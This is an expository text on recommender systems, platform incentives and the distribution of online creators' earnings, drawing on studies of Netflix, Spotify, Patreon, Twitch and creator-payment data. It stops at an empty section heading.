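A recommender could play the same ten songs to 100 listeners, one song from each of ten kinds of music. Each person would hear a variety, but the group would hear only ten songs in total. If the recommender instead played each listener ten songs of a single kind, and no two listeners heard the same song, each person would hear less variety but the group would hear a thousand songs. The first case is worse for most creators and may be better for listeners who like a mixture.

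A field experiment on Spotify found this trade-off. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz et al., 2020) compared personalised podcast recommendations, based on users' music listening, with podcasts popular in their demographic group. Personalisation increased podcast streams per user by about 29%. It reduced the variety of podcasts that the average person heard by about 12%, but increased variety across the population by about 6%.

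*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on a much larger scale. It uses the viewing records of two million American Netflix users over five weeks in 2025, when about 7,000 titles were available to them. Simply comparing recommended titles with others would overstate the effect of recommendations, because Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to watch them anyway. The researchers therefore relied on the random variation that Netflix's own exploration creates. They checked their model against a separate experiment in which Netflix randomly showed some kinds of titles more often and others less. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with what viewers did.

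The study then calculated what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender. Engagement here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, which rises when a few titles dominate.

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
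| Matrix factorization, a form of collaborative filtering | −4% | +37.5% |

Viewing under the current system is almost as spread out as it would be with random recommendations, and people watch considerably more. These estimates come from a model, and most of the researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it. The estimates are still strong evidence that better personalisation can reduce concentration. Personalisation isn't enough by itself, however, because matrix factorization, an older personalised method, gave results nearly as concentrated as a list of hits.

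Netflix's targeting helped titles of middling popularity most, because they appeal strongly to a sizeable group who might not find them otherwise. The biggest hits needed less help, and the smallest titles may have been too obscure for the system to target well. If creators are like Netflix titles in this respect, a good recommender helps someone with a moderate following more than someone with almost none. The comparison is rough, because Netflix chooses what enters its catalogue, whereas anyone can post a video online.

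Zielnicki and colleagues decline to say how much better off viewers were, because more viewing doesn't always mean more enjoyment. The Spotify experiment has the same limitation.

Research on MovieLens, a film recommendation website run by academics, comes closer to measuring how viewers benefit from recommendations. In a 2023 field experiment, Guy Aridor and colleagues found that recommendations make people aware of a film and also give them information about whether they would like it, which is a benefit in itself if the information is accurate. In an earlier study of MovieLens records, Tien Nguyen and colleagues (2014) found that people who followed recommendations rated the films they watched more highly than people who didn't. The range of films that users saw narrowed slightly over time in both groups, but less among those who followed recommendations. Users chose for themselves whether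 to follow recommendations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Adding a song to one of Spotify's popular playlists caused a significant rise in its streams, according to a study by Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel that Calvano and colleagues describe. The study compared songs that made the list with songs that barely missed it. All of these songs were already fairly successful, so the finding may not hold for other songs.

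### When an assistant chooses

A feed leaves the final choice to the viewer, but an AI assistant may pick a single item and play or buy it. The second-ranked creator gets some attention in a feed but might get none from an assistant. That could make attention markets more winner-take-all, unless assistants know people's tastes well enough to pick different creators for different people. Both possibilities are conjecture.

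Tests of assistants so far have mostly involved shopping. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had AI customers deal with AI businesses in a simulated market. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues randomly varied the layout and details of a mock online shop. All the models favoured products in the top row, but different models favoured different columns. They avoided products marked as sponsored and favoured those the shop endorsed.

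The effect of fame is harder to test. The shopping models responded to ratings and reviews broadly as people do, which helps products that are already popular, but the strength of the response varied widely between models. A product's market share could also rise substantially when the seller's AI made small changes to its description to suit the buying models. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* that such effects differ between models and that the advantage can shrink as more sellers use the same techniques. Today's assistants are considerably stronger than those of 2025 and may have different biases.

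Zheng and colleagues' paper, from November 2026, asks when competition among platforms helps people who use such an assistant. In their model, the assistant asks several platforms for a recommendation and picks one. An item's true value to the user, r, lies between 0 and 1. The platform reports

A = r + λ(1 − r),

where λ is the degree of exaggeration. At λ = 0 the report is honest, and at λ = 1 every item appears perfect. The assistant learns an item's true value only after the user has consumed it.

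If the assistant trusts what platforms report, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims to be a perfect match, because a platform that claimed less would only lose users. The reports then carry no information, and the assistant might as well choose at random. A user who already had a good platform can therefore be worse off with access to all of them than with that one alone.

The assistant can correct for this by remembering how much each platform has exaggerated and subtracting that amount from the platform's next claim. This works even if platforms never become honest, but it takes time because each choice tests only one platform. Suppose accurate comparison would raise the user's average value by G, each platform exaggerates by a constant amount, and the assistant fully updates its record after each choice. With n platforms, n/G choices guarantee that the user does at least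 as well on average as by staying put. For ten platforms and a gain of 0.1, that is 100 choices. The guarantee no longer holds if the exaggeration varies too much.

The early losses can be large. Suppose a user's original platform always delivers items worth 0.5. Of 19 new platforms, one delivers items worth 1 and the others deliver nothing of value, but all claim to be perfect. Over the first ten choices, the user gets an average of at most 0.15.

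In a simulated market with 128 users and 4,096 rounds of choices, platforms learned how much to exaggerate, and assistants that kept records eventually raised average value by 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1. About a third of users still did worse than if they had stayed with their original platform. A second simulation used descriptions of musical instruments sold on Amazon and divided the products among invented platforms. Keeping records again improved the assistants' choices, but users did no better on average than with a single platform, because the platforms' best offers differed too little to make up for the assistants' mistakes.

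## What platforms optimise and how creators respond

A platform's staff decide what its ranking should maximise, and the most profitable goal may not be the best one for viewers. Suppose an evening on a video site is worth $5 more to someone than their next-best way of spending it. A site that sells advertising can add ads until the evening is worth only slightly more than the alternative, and the viewer will still come back. Creators adapt their work to whatever the ranking rewards, so the goal affects what gets made as well as who sees it.

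### A feed designed to sell advertising

Chen, Li and Preuss (2025), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, model a single platform that earns money only from ads. Each viewer cares about one category, such as cookery, and gets nothing from other content or ads. Viewing anything, including ads, takes up some of the viewer's time. Creators value attention from anyone, interested or not, and the quality of their work equals ability times effort. The platform mixes content and ads so that viewers can't pick out the parts they like, and viewers leave if the feed as a whole isn't worth their time.

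A platform can gain overall by showing an able creator's cookery videos to people who don't cook, even though it could have sold those people's attention to advertisers. A creator who expects a bigger audience works harder and makes better videos, and cookery fans will put up with more ads to watch them.

An invented example shows the pattern. There are four equally popular categories, and in each one creators' abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 20. Effort costs a creator the square of the amount supplied. A unit of attention is worth 1 to the creator who receives it and costs the viewer 2. The most profitable feed then treats creators as follows:

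| Ability | Who sees the work | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Nobody | 0 |
| 4 to 8 | Everyone interested in the category (25% of viewers) | 0.5 |
| 8 to 16 | Those viewers and some others (25% rising to 100%) | 0.5 rising to 1 |
| Above 16 | All viewers | 1 |

For creators with ability between 8 and 16, audience size grows with the square of ability. A creator of ability 12 reaches 56% of viewers and one of ability 8 reaches 25%, so 50% more ability brings 2.25 times the audience. Rosen's theory attributes such gaps to audiences' choices, but here the platform creates them by rewarding creators with reach.

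Viewers in this example spend about 20% of their attention on content they care about, 29% on content meant for other people and 51% on ads. Neither side gains overall, because creators work until their effort offsets the value of the attention they get, and viewers get just enough enjoyment to make up for their time.

### Where the inefficiency lies

Chen, Li and Preuss compare this feed with one that maximises the combined gains of viewers and creators. In the example, which weights each side's gains equally, the second feed shows the same videos to the same people and removes only the ads. It still includes irrelevant videos because the added reach motivates the best creators. All of the inefficiency therefore comes from the 51% of attention that goes to ads.

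The comparison changes when viewers' time is less valuable relative to creators' enjoyment of being seen. If viewers value a unit of their attention at 1.5 instead of 2, the platform excludes creators with abilities below 3, while the welfare-maximising feed admits anyone above about 2.8. That feed also requires less effort from the weakest creators, so someone of ability 3 puts in 0.375 units instead of 0.5. The platform therefore excludes too many creators and requires too much effort from those just above its cutoff, as well as showing ads. If viewers value a unit of attention no more than creators do, the welfare-maximising feed shows everything to everyone, provided viewers are still willing to stay.

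The 2025 paper concludes that a welfare-maximising feed would also match viewers better with their interests and make top creators less dominant. Its formal result doesn't support this, because the better feed doesn't show a top creator to fewer people in any of these cases.

The benchmark also leaves out advertisers and the platform's profit. An ad that takes $2 worth of a viewer's time but creates $3 of value for an advertiser raises total welfare, even though the viewer loses. Total welfare doesn't rise if the advertiser gains only by taking customers from a rival.

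The revised version of the paper, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), drops the welfare benchmark and assumes that the platform can't directly observe creators' abilities or how much each viewer values quality. The platform then has to leave most users some of the gain, or able creators would put in less effort and keen viewers would browse less. Because it gains less from motivating creators, the platform admits fewer of them, and some small categories disappear. Limits on the use of personal data could therefore help the viewers who remain but leave people with unusual tastes nothing to watch.

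Both versions also let the platform pay creators money. The more a platform earns from each ad, the more it prefers to reward top creators with cash rather than by showing their work to viewers who aren't interested in it, and the better its recommendations fit viewers' interests. Restrictions on targeted advertising could have the opposite effect by making attention a cheaper reward than cash. Chen and colleagues don't test these model predictions on data from real platforms.

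### When sellers fund the platform

Shops and search engines often earn their money from the sellers they list. *Platform-Controlled Search and Distortions in Attention Allocation* (Cai, Gautier and Wolthoff, 2026) models a platform that decides which sellers each buyer sees and takes a share of the sellers' profits. Sellers set their own prices and are either niche, offering something excellent that only some buyers want, or mass-market, offering something adequate that everyone wants.

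When a buyer sees only one suitable offer, the seller can charge the product's full value, leaving the buyer with no gain. With two or more suitable offers, sellers have to compete, and the buyer keeps some of the value. The platform therefore earns most when buyers see exactly one suitable offer.

Suppose the number of suitable niche offers that a buyer sees varies randomly around an average of λ, following a Poisson distribution. The probabilities are

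exactly one: λe^(−λ)

two or more: 1 − e^(−λ) − λe^(−λ).

The first peaks when λ is 1, while the second keeps rising. The platform therefore includes niche sellers until a buyer can expect about one suitable niche offer, and gives most of the remaining places to mass-market sellers.

Cai and colleagues apply the model to Amazon by assuming that a buyer looks at 20 products and that about 24% of niche products suit any given buyer. A list of only niche products would contain 4.8 suitable ones on average, with a 95% chance of at least two. The most profitable list has about four niche products and 16 mass-market ones, which cuts the chance of at least two suitable niche products to 26%. Buyers lose 63% of the benefit they could have had. A similar calculation for Google's search results puts the loss at 44%.

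These percentages are illustrative because they depend on an assumption about how much better niche products are (8.6 times as valuable in the Amazon case) and on both companies behaving as the model predicts. They also measure only buyers' losses. When buyers see a great many offers, half of the loss comes from poorer matches and half from sellers' higher profits. The platform's share of those profits is a transfer from buyers. In the model, entry costs use up the sellers' share (rent dissipation).

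The platform's choice is harmless when buyers see only a few offers. If even an all-niche list would contain no more than one suitable product on average, the platform shows that list, which is also best for buyers as long as niche products are valuable enough. The harm also shrinks when dissatisfied buyers can leave, and disappears if enough of them would. If they stay and search harder, the platform fills nearly all the extra places with mass-market products. In Chen, Li and Preuss's model, a rival service would similarly limit the number of ads, because viewers could switch to it.

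Cai and colleagues expect less of this distortion at Spotify, because most of its revenue comes from subscribers. Discovery Mode is a partial exception, since Spotify keeps more of the royalties on the songs it promotes. Most online videos have no individual price, so the argument about sellers' prices applies to them only by analogy.

### How creators choose what to make

Creators can respond to a ranking by changing their subject. Suppose 70 people like only pop and 30 like only folk, and two equally good singers each choose a genre. The recommender sends each listener to a singer in the genre they like, and splits a genre's listeners equally if both singers choose it. If both singers choose pop, each gets 35 listeners. Switching to folk would bring only 30, so both stay in pop and the folk fans have nobody to listen to.

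One singer in each genre would serve all 100 people, so competition for listeners loses 30% of the possible benefit. The second pop singer gets an audience only by taking listeners from the first, which is called business stealing. A third singer would solve the problem here, because three pop singers would get about 23 listeners each and one of them would do better by switching to folk. In general, all n creators choose the larger genre when its audience divided by n is bigger than the smaller genre's whole audience.

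The loss can be greater when there are many small genres. Suppose ten singers can choose between pop, with 101 fans, and nine other genres with 10 fans each. All ten choose pop because they get 10.1 fans each, slightly more than the 10 they would get in another genre. This leaves 90 of the 191 fans, or 47%, with no singer in their genre.

In this kind of market, the loss is at most half the listeners that the best arrangement would reach. Each singer already has at least as many listeners as any empty genre would bring, because otherwise they would move to it. The best arrangement could fill at most one empty genre per singer, so it could at most double the total audience.

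Fan Yao and colleagues derive a more general limit on the user welfare lost to competition between creators in *How bad is top-k recommendation under competing content creators?* (2023), which studies recommenders that show each user the k best matches. They find that the maximum share of welfare lost depends on k and on how randomly users choose from the list.

Some creators try to please both audiences at once. Meena Jagadeesan, Nikhil Garg and Jacob Steinhardt allow for this in *Supply-side equilibria in recommender systems* (2023), where creators choose how strongly their work appeals to each taste and each user gets only the best match. Suppose a song with pop appeal a and folk appeal b costs

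(a² + b²)^(β/2),

where a higher β means that costs rise more steeply with quality. A pop song with an appeal of 1 costs 1, and so does a folk song, so making both costs 2. A crossover song with an appeal of 1 to each group costs 2^(β/2), which is about 1.4 if β is 1 and 4 if β is 4. If the two groups are the same size, creators converge on crossover songs when β is below 2 and specialise when it is above 2.

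In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) find that when creators seek as much exposure as possible, the diversity of their work depends strongly on how much the recommender explores.

More exploration doesn't necessarily increase variety, because random exploration can weaken the reward for serving a small audience well. Suppose four singers compete for 70 pop fans and 30 folk fans, who all listen to whatever the recommender picks. If it always picks a matching song when there is one, four pop singers get 25 listeners each, and any one of them could get 30 by switching to folk. Now suppose it explores by picking at random, with each matching song three times as likely to be picked as each non-matching one. A lone folk singer would get 15 folk fans and 7 pop fans, which is fewer than the 25 listeners each singer gets when all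 four sing pop, so none of them switches.

Creators also choose how good to make their work. Zhu, Cheung and Xie (2025), in *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets*, model a market in which audiences respond to visibility, quality and popularity, and creators then adjust their quality to the income they expect. An item's share of popularity is proportional to

(quality × visibility)^(1/(1 − r)),

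where r measures how much people copy one another. If r is 0.5, an item with twice the visibility of an equally good rival becomes four times as popular. A capable creator with little visibility may then find that good work doesn't pay. Under some conditions, the same market can settle into different outcomes depending on where it starts, so an early advantage can last even when creators are free to improve.

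### Engagement bait and bought followers

Hron and colleagues cite the large search engine optimisation industry, which helps websites rank higher, as evidence that people adapt their work to algorithms. Chen, Li and Preuss mention groups of students who spend hours filming together, hoping TikTok will make their video go viral, though this evidence is anecdotal.

Engagement bait is content that prompts people to respond so that it will rank higher. In X's August 2026 code, a predicted reply had ten times the weight of a predicted like, so a question that irritated people into answering could outrank a post they enjoyed more.

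Facebook announced in December 2017 that it would demote posts that asked for votes, reactions, shares, tags or comments to gain reach. More recently, X decided for the same reason to stop counting predicted replies for posts labelled as reply bait. These policies suggest the practice was common enough to worry both companies, but they don't show how much viewers lost.

Some people buy the appearance of popularity instead. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that a company called Devumi had supplied more than 200 million followers on Twitter (now X) from a stock of at least 3.5 million automated accounts. Its customers included athletes, comedians and models.

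Followers bought for display are a positional good, because their value depends on how many rivals have. When rivals all buy them, the work of creating and detecting the fake accounts is wasted. Fake popularity can also mislead audiences, as the reversed rankings did in the Music Lab follow-up.

### Changing what the ranking rewards

One remedy for crowding is to reward creators for what they add rather than for audience size. In *Rethinking incentives in recommender systems* (2024), Yao and colleagues show that a common class of reward schemes, in which better-matched work always earns more, inevitably loses a fixed share of the possible welfare. They propose rewarding creators for how far their work surpasses the work ranked below it. Two equally good pop singers would then earn nothing, because listeners would be no worse off if either left. If one moved to folk, that singer could earn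 the full value of serving 30 people, and all 100 listeners would have someone to hear.

The drawback is that a copycat could wipe out an established singer's income with an equally good imitation that benefits nobody. The platform would also have to estimate what each person would have enjoyed otherwise, which is much harder than counting plays.

Guaranteed exploration gives every newcomer some views, so good work is less likely to go unnoticed. But views that don't depend on quality give creators no reason to improve. In the extreme case that Chen, Li and Preuss consider, the platform recommends everything to everyone, so creators make no effort and viewers leave. A generous guarantee would also reward people for uploading large amounts of AI-generated work.

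A short trial that continues only if the first viewers respond well preserves creators' incentive to do good work, but those viewers still spend time on content that fails. Because creators' responses can undo an algorithm's intended effect, Hron and colleagues suggest using models of creator behaviour to audit the algorithm before a platform adopts it.

Platforms could also make entry harder. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, explain that when the total reward is fixed, unlimited entry can drive average quality towards zero, because each of n creators can spend only 1/n of the reward on average without making a loss. Paying only the top few places already discourages entry, because a newcomer with the same costs as the existing creators can't expect to make a profit while those creators keep up their current quality.

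An entry fee can strengthen competition further if the platform adds the money to the prizes. In one example, three equally able creators compete for two prizes of 0.5. The platform charges each creator 0.5 and redistributes the money so that, after the fee, the winner gains 1 and the others gain nothing. The expected quality of the best work rises from 0.45 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, but average quality stays at one third, so viewers gain only if they mostly watch the best. Newcomers must also pay the fee in advance, the same obstacle that kept talented actors out in Terviö's account of the film industry.

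When creators differ in ability, a fee drives some of them out. Zhu, Xie and Cheung simulated 30 creators who had different costs and earned rewards in proportion to quality. As the fee rose, the creators with the lowest-quality work left first and total quality fell. The best work improved at low fees but got worse at high ones.

A less drastic remedy is to predict people's tastes better. Recommenders commonly use regularisation, which pulls their estimates of a person's tastes towards zero when there is little data. This makes predictions steadier but biases them against tastes for kinds of item that are rare in the catalogue. Suppose a listener's true taste is 0.8 for pop and 0.6 for folk, and the system has recorded the listener's reactions to nine pop songs and one folk song. With a regularisation strength of 1, its estimates average 0.72 for pop and only 0.3 for folk.

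This does no harm if the choice is between pure pop and pure folk songs, because pop still correctly ranks first. But creators who tailor songs to the estimate will put in too little folk. Their songs score 0.97 for this listener, where 1 is a perfect match. Reducing the regularisation strength to 0.1 raises the score to 0.999.

Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, tested this idea in simulations based on film ratings and Amazon product reviews. In every version they tried, the best level of regularisation was lower when creators competed than when the content was fixed. In their theoretical model, the difference was clear for users who preferred popular content, but for those who preferred niche content, weak regularisation was best whether or not creators competed. Weaker regularisation also makes predictions noisier, so a few untypical clicks can distort the system's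 estimate of someone's tastes, especially when it has little other data about them.

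## What online creators earn

The models so far predict that a few creators will earn much more than the rest, but not how much more. Platforms rarely publish what individuals earn, so researchers have relied on surveys, company reports, a magazine's estimates, a subscription site's records and a leak of payment data. These sources cover different people and different parts of their income.

### Earnings on Patreon

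Patreon is a website where fans pay creators a monthly subscription, often for extra content. It does little to help people discover creators, so most fans come from other platforms. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2025) therefore uses Patreon earnings as a sign of how those platforms distribute attention.

The table uses purchased Patreon records for March of 2018, 2021 and 2024 and covers creators who earned more than $10 in the month. To separate the platforms, it leaves out creators who had linked accounts on more than one and groups the rest by the account they had linked. The medians and means are monthly and combine the three years, while the exponents are for 2024.

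| Linked account | Median | Mean | Power-law exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | $47 | $250 | 1.80 |
| Instagram | $59 | $226 | 1.84 |
| Twitch | $46 | $198 | 1.93 |
| Facebook | $47 | $149 | 1.94 |
| None (Patreon only) | $57 | $278 | 2.24 |
| Twitter | $72 | $373 | 2.35 |

Most of these creators earn very little from Patreon. Three-quarters of those linked to Twitter, the best-paid group, earned less than $215 a month. The means are three to five times the medians because a few people earn far more, including one who made $211,321 in one month. The figures exclude income from other sources, such as YouTube advertising.

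Strauss and colleagues conclude that platforms with powerful recommenders, such as YouTube and Instagram, favour top earners at the expense of a creator "middle class". They find that earnings became more concentrated over time on four of the platforms, with the biggest change on Instagram, where the exponent fell from about 2.1 to 1.84. But earnings among Twitter creators became less concentrated after 2021. They recommend that platforms show people more little-known work.

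### What an exponent means

Suppose everyone earns at least m. In a pure power law with exponent α, the fraction of people who earn more than x is (m/x)^(α − 1). If α is above 2, those people's share of all income is (m/x)^(α − 2). Combining the two gives the share that goes to the top fraction p:

share = p^((α − 2)/(α − 1)).

At an exponent of 2.5, the top 1% receive the cube root of 0.01, or about 22%, of all income. At 2.1, they receive about 66%.

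| Exponent | Earning ten times as much is rarer by a factor of | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 32% | 10% |
| 2.5 | 32 | 46% | 22% |
| 2.1 | 13 | 81% | 66% |

The formula doesn't work when the exponent is 2 or lower. Average income then keeps growing as more people join, because eventually someone joins who earns more than many of the others combined, and the top 1% have no fixed share. Real earnings have limits, so they must eventually fall below the line that such an exponent predicts, and Strauss and colleagues note that the highest Patreon earnings do so on most platforms. An exponent of 1.8 therefore overstates how concentrated earnings are at the very top.

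Strauss and colleagues give 1.5 as the typical exponent for capital and wealth, and conclude that creators' earnings resemble income from capital more than wages. But the exponents they compare are defined differently. The 1.5 comes from a survey by the economist Xavier Gabaix and is a value of α − 1, which describes how fast the fraction of people above a given level of wealth falls as that level rises. The Patreon estimates are of α itself. The comparable exponent for wealth is about 2.5, so creators' earnings are more concentrated than wealth, although the paper's figures make them look slightly less concentrated.

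The journal version, *"Rich-get-richer"?* (2026), calls the value of 2 a "Pareto exponent", a term that usually refers to α − 1. A reader who assumed the usual meaning would calculate that the top 1% receive only 10% of earnings.

### Can earnings reveal the algorithm?

To connect the exponent with exploration, Strauss and colleagues use a model of preferential attachment. Creators and views arrive at the same steady rate. A fraction γ of the views goes to creators picked at random, and the rest follow existing popularity. Once t creators have arrived, someone with x views gains more at an average rate of

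γ/t + (1 − γ)x/t.

Creators who arrived early have had longer to grow. Among those with large audiences, the number of views is roughly proportional to (t/j)^(1 − γ) for the creator who arrived at time j. To have ten times another creator's audience, someone must have arrived when there were 10^(1/(1 − γ)) times fewer creators. The fraction of creators with more than x views therefore falls in proportion to x^(−1/(1 − γ)), and the exponent is one higher:

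α = 1 + 1/(1 − γ).

Herbert Simon's formula has the same form, with the newcomers' share of views in place of γ.

In the model, the exponent approaches 2 as γ falls to zero and can't go lower. YouTube's exponent of 1.8 would require a γ of −0.25, which is impossible because γ is the share of views sent to random creators. Instagram, Twitch and Facebook also have estimates below 2. The model therefore can't have produced the exponents that Strauss and colleagues report for these four platforms, although they call it an excellent fit for all four. Earnings could have a lower exponent than attention if creators with bigger audiences also earned more per fan, but then the formula could no longer be used to calculate the amount of exploration.

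The data are also incomplete because creators can hide their earnings on Patreon, and the most successful are the most likely to do so. About 34.5% of the earnings in the original records were missing. Strauss and colleagues estimated them from each creator's number of paying and non-paying members, type of work and year. Leaving these creators out would have removed much of the top of the distribution. But the average error was about $81 a month, more than the median creator earned on any of the platforms. The estimates also matter most among the high earners, who determine the exponent.

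The sample size is also unclear. The paper reports 104,719, but the rows of its summary table add up to 201,079, and it doesn't explain the difference. The smaller number may count distinct people, since the table combines three years and someone who used Patreon in all three would appear three times.

Comparing platforms is difficult because the exponents cover different shares of each platform's creators. On YouTube, the power law covers about 47% of creators. On Twitter, it covers only the roughly 5% who earn more than $2,114 a month. Twitter creators were also more likely to make adult or other "not safe for work" material (58% in 2024, compared with 12% of YouTube creators). Their higher median earnings may reflect what fans will pay for that material more than how Twitter ranks posts.

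Concentration is also only loosely linked to low earnings among mid-level creators. YouTube has the lowest exponent, but its creators earn more on average than those on Instagram, Twitch or Facebook. The median Instagram creator earns more than the median creator who uses only Patreon.

The trend over time depends on three months of data, and the 2018 sample includes only 54 Twitch creators and 414 Instagram creators. Instagram's change is the largest reported but among the least certain, because the paper dates Instagram's exponent of 2.1 to 2021 in one place and to 2018 in another, and its three estimation methods give different results for Instagram in 2024.

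The study's main limitation is that it doesn't compare earnings before and after a known change to a recommender. The journal version more cautiously describes algorithms as a plausible cause, and adds that differences in how many followers become paying fans, and in how much they will pay, may be just as important.

### The Twitch leak

Twitch is a useful test because it relied much less on recommendations during the period of the leaked data. Houssard, Pilati and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Monetization in online streaming platforms* as one of the few large platforms without an algorithmic recommender, apart from random suggestions and lists based on what a viewer had already watched. They expected earnings to be fairly equal because Twitch encourages close ties between streamers and small groups of fans.

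In October 2021 someone leaked Twitch's payment records. Houssard and colleagues used published lists of the 10,000 streamers whom Twitch had paid most between August 2019 and October 2021. Over that period, the highest-paid streamer received $9.5 million and the lowest-paid received $23,520, or about $11,000 a year. Payments to these streamers followed a power law with an exponent of 2.13 and had a Gini coefficient of 0.57. By extending the power law to all 9.2 million streamers, they estimated a Gini coefficient of about 0.93.

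So earnings can be extremely unequal without a powerful recommender. Houssard and colleagues suggest that people faced with too many channels save time by choosing streamers others already watch. Recommenders may still affect earnings elsewhere, but this finding weakens the case for blaming them whenever earnings follow a power law.

The leak also shows why earnings are an imperfect measure of attention. The most successful streamers earned less from Twitch per hour watched. Among the top 1,000, revenue was roughly proportional to the number of subscribers raised to the power 0.8, so a streamer with ten times as many subscribers earned only about six times as much. If the same were true elsewhere, audiences would be more concentrated than earnings.

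The most widely quoted figure from the leak is the *Wall Street Journal*'s finding that the top 1% of streamers received more than half the money. MeinMMO's *How much money do “normal” Twitch streamers earn?* (2021) reports that the newspaper analysed nearly 4.9 million accounts and excluded about 900,000 that had earned nothing or lost money. Twitch distributed $889 million in 2021 up to September, of which the top 1% received $529 million, or about 60%. Half of the streamers earned less than $28, and many of them may have received nothing because Twitch pays out only once a balance reaches $100.

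Only 0.06% of the streamers in the records earned more than $67,521, the median income of an American household. But the records exclude sponsorship and some exclusive contracts, so they miss part of what the biggest streamers made. They also include anyone who earned a few cents, even people who never intended to make a living from streaming.

### Who counts as a musician on Spotify?

The choice of whom to count makes an even bigger difference on Spotify. Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026) lists the company's latest royalty figures alongside those for 2017.

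| Annual royalties above | Artists in 2017 | Artists in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 91,200 | 303,200 |
| $10,000 | 23,400 | 81,100 |
| $100,000 | 4,300 | 13,800 |
| $1 million | 460 | 1,540 |
| $5 million | 50 | 230 |
| $10 million | 10 | 80 |

About 13 million people have uploaded at least one track, and only 0.6% of them generated more than $10,000. But nearly 8 million of the uploaders have released fewer than ten songs. Spotify estimates there are about 250,000 professional or aspiring professional artists, based on how many have regular listeners and a substantial catalogue and how many list live events. The number of artists who generated more than $10,000 is about 32% of that estimate.

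Neither percentage measures a newcomer's chance of success. The first includes people who uploaded a song for fun, and the second leaves out many who hoped for a career but never attracted enough listeners or performed live. Estimating the welfare effects requires knowing how many people gave something up to compete, which Spotify can't observe.

Together, the 1,540 artists above $1 million generated at least $2.86 billion, about a quarter of the roughly $11 billion that Spotify paid out. This minimum assumes that each artist only just passed the highest threshold they reached.

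They also show that a single exponent does not fit the whole range. Artists earning above $100,000 are about 6 times as rare as those above $10,000. Those above $1 million are 9 times as rare again, and those above $10 million are a further 19 times as rare. A pure power law would give the same factor at each step. The exponents for the three steps are about 1.8, 1.95 and 2.3, so fitting only the top earners gives a higher exponent than including the middle. The same effect could help explain Twitter's high exponent on Patreon, which describes only its top earners.

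### The richest fifty

The most visible earnings figures come from *Forbes* magazine, which publishes an annual list of 50 leading creators. Tubefilter's *Forbes' latest top 50 creators list has arrived* (2026) reports that the creators on the latest list earned an estimated $1.02 billion, up 20% from $853 million the year before. The YouTuber Jimmy Donaldson, known as MrBeast, accounted for $300 million of that total.

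*Forbes* put Donaldson's earnings at $85 million in 2025, according to Net Influencer's *Forbes top 50 creator revenue exceeds 850 million in 2025* (2025). The other 49 creators on each year's list therefore earned about $768 million in 2025 and $720 million in 2026, so Donaldson's increase was larger than the growth of the whole list.

*Forbes* considers followers, engagement and entrepreneurship as well as earnings, so these may not be the 50 highest earners. In 2026 it ranked the dancer Charli D'Amelio, who earned $18 million, above the streamer IShowSpeed, who earned $30 million. The earnings include income from food brands, films and television as well as online video, so they reflect what a creator can earn from having an audience more than what a platform pays for it.

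### Who receives the advertising money?

*The State of Creator Compensation*, a report by CreatorIQ, which runs marketing campaigns for brands, found that 10% of creators received 62% of advertising payments. It covers 14,400 creators whom brands or agencies paid directly through CreatorIQ in 2025. The figure has circulated widely in 2026, and Qué!'s *La economía de creadores de contenido se concentra* (2026), for example, presents it as a fact about creators in general.

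Among creators with deals through CreatorIQ, the top 1% received 21% of the money, the next 9% received 41%, and everyone else shared 38%. The average creator received $11,400 and the median creator $3,000. These figures exclude deals made elsewhere and the advertising revenue that YouTube shares with its creators. The payments total about $164 million. American advertisers spent $37 billion on creators that year (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining creator economy*).

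The top 1% have a much smaller share here than on Twitch, partly because this group contains only creators who had won a paid deal. Including every creator who wanted a deal but didn't get one would make the payments look far more unequal.

Briefly's *Creator income inequality is rising as top influencers rake in big paydays* gives earlier figures from CreatorIQ, in which the top 10% received 53% of payments in 2023. A rise like this can happen without anyone losing money. Suppose ten creators earn $10,000 each and 90 earn $1,000 each, so the top 10% receive 53%. If 200 newcomers then earn $100 each, the top 10% of the larger group receive 57%, even though the original creators earn the same as before. In 2025 the number of creators in CreatorIQ's campaigns grew by 183% and total payments by 59%, so the average payment per creator fell by about 44%.

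### Revenue, profit and hours

Almost all of these figures are revenue. A streamer who receives $30,000 and spends $12,000 on equipment and editing has $18,000 left before tax. In a CreatorIQ survey of 300 creators, 62% paid for some help, from occasional video editing to full-time staff. Visa's *Monetized* (2025) found that 86% of the creators it surveyed used their own money to fund their work. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Donaldson, whose net worth was $2.6 billion, said he had to borrow cash.

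Spotify's royalty figures include the share that labels and others take. YouTube's payments to creators exclude the 45% of advertising revenue that YouTube keeps on longer videos, but creators' production costs still have to be subtracted. Comparing one person's Spotify royalties with another's YouTube income can therefore mislead readers about who is better off.

A creator's hours matter as much as the income. A person who earns $8,000 from five hours of streaming a week may be doing well, while someone who gave up a salaried job for the same $8,000 probably isn't. TheWrap's *A 67% Majority of Creators Earn Less Than $10,000 per Year* (2026) describes a survey of 5,095 creators in which 62% said this work was not their main source of income. Low earnings in this group may come from a hobby or a second job, so they don't show how many creators have failed.

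Survey results also depend heavily on who is surveyed. The 300 creators in CreatorIQ's earlier survey earned $44,293 on average, and 11% earned at least $100,000. All of them had more than 5,000 followers, so the survey excluded most beginners.

### One year or many?

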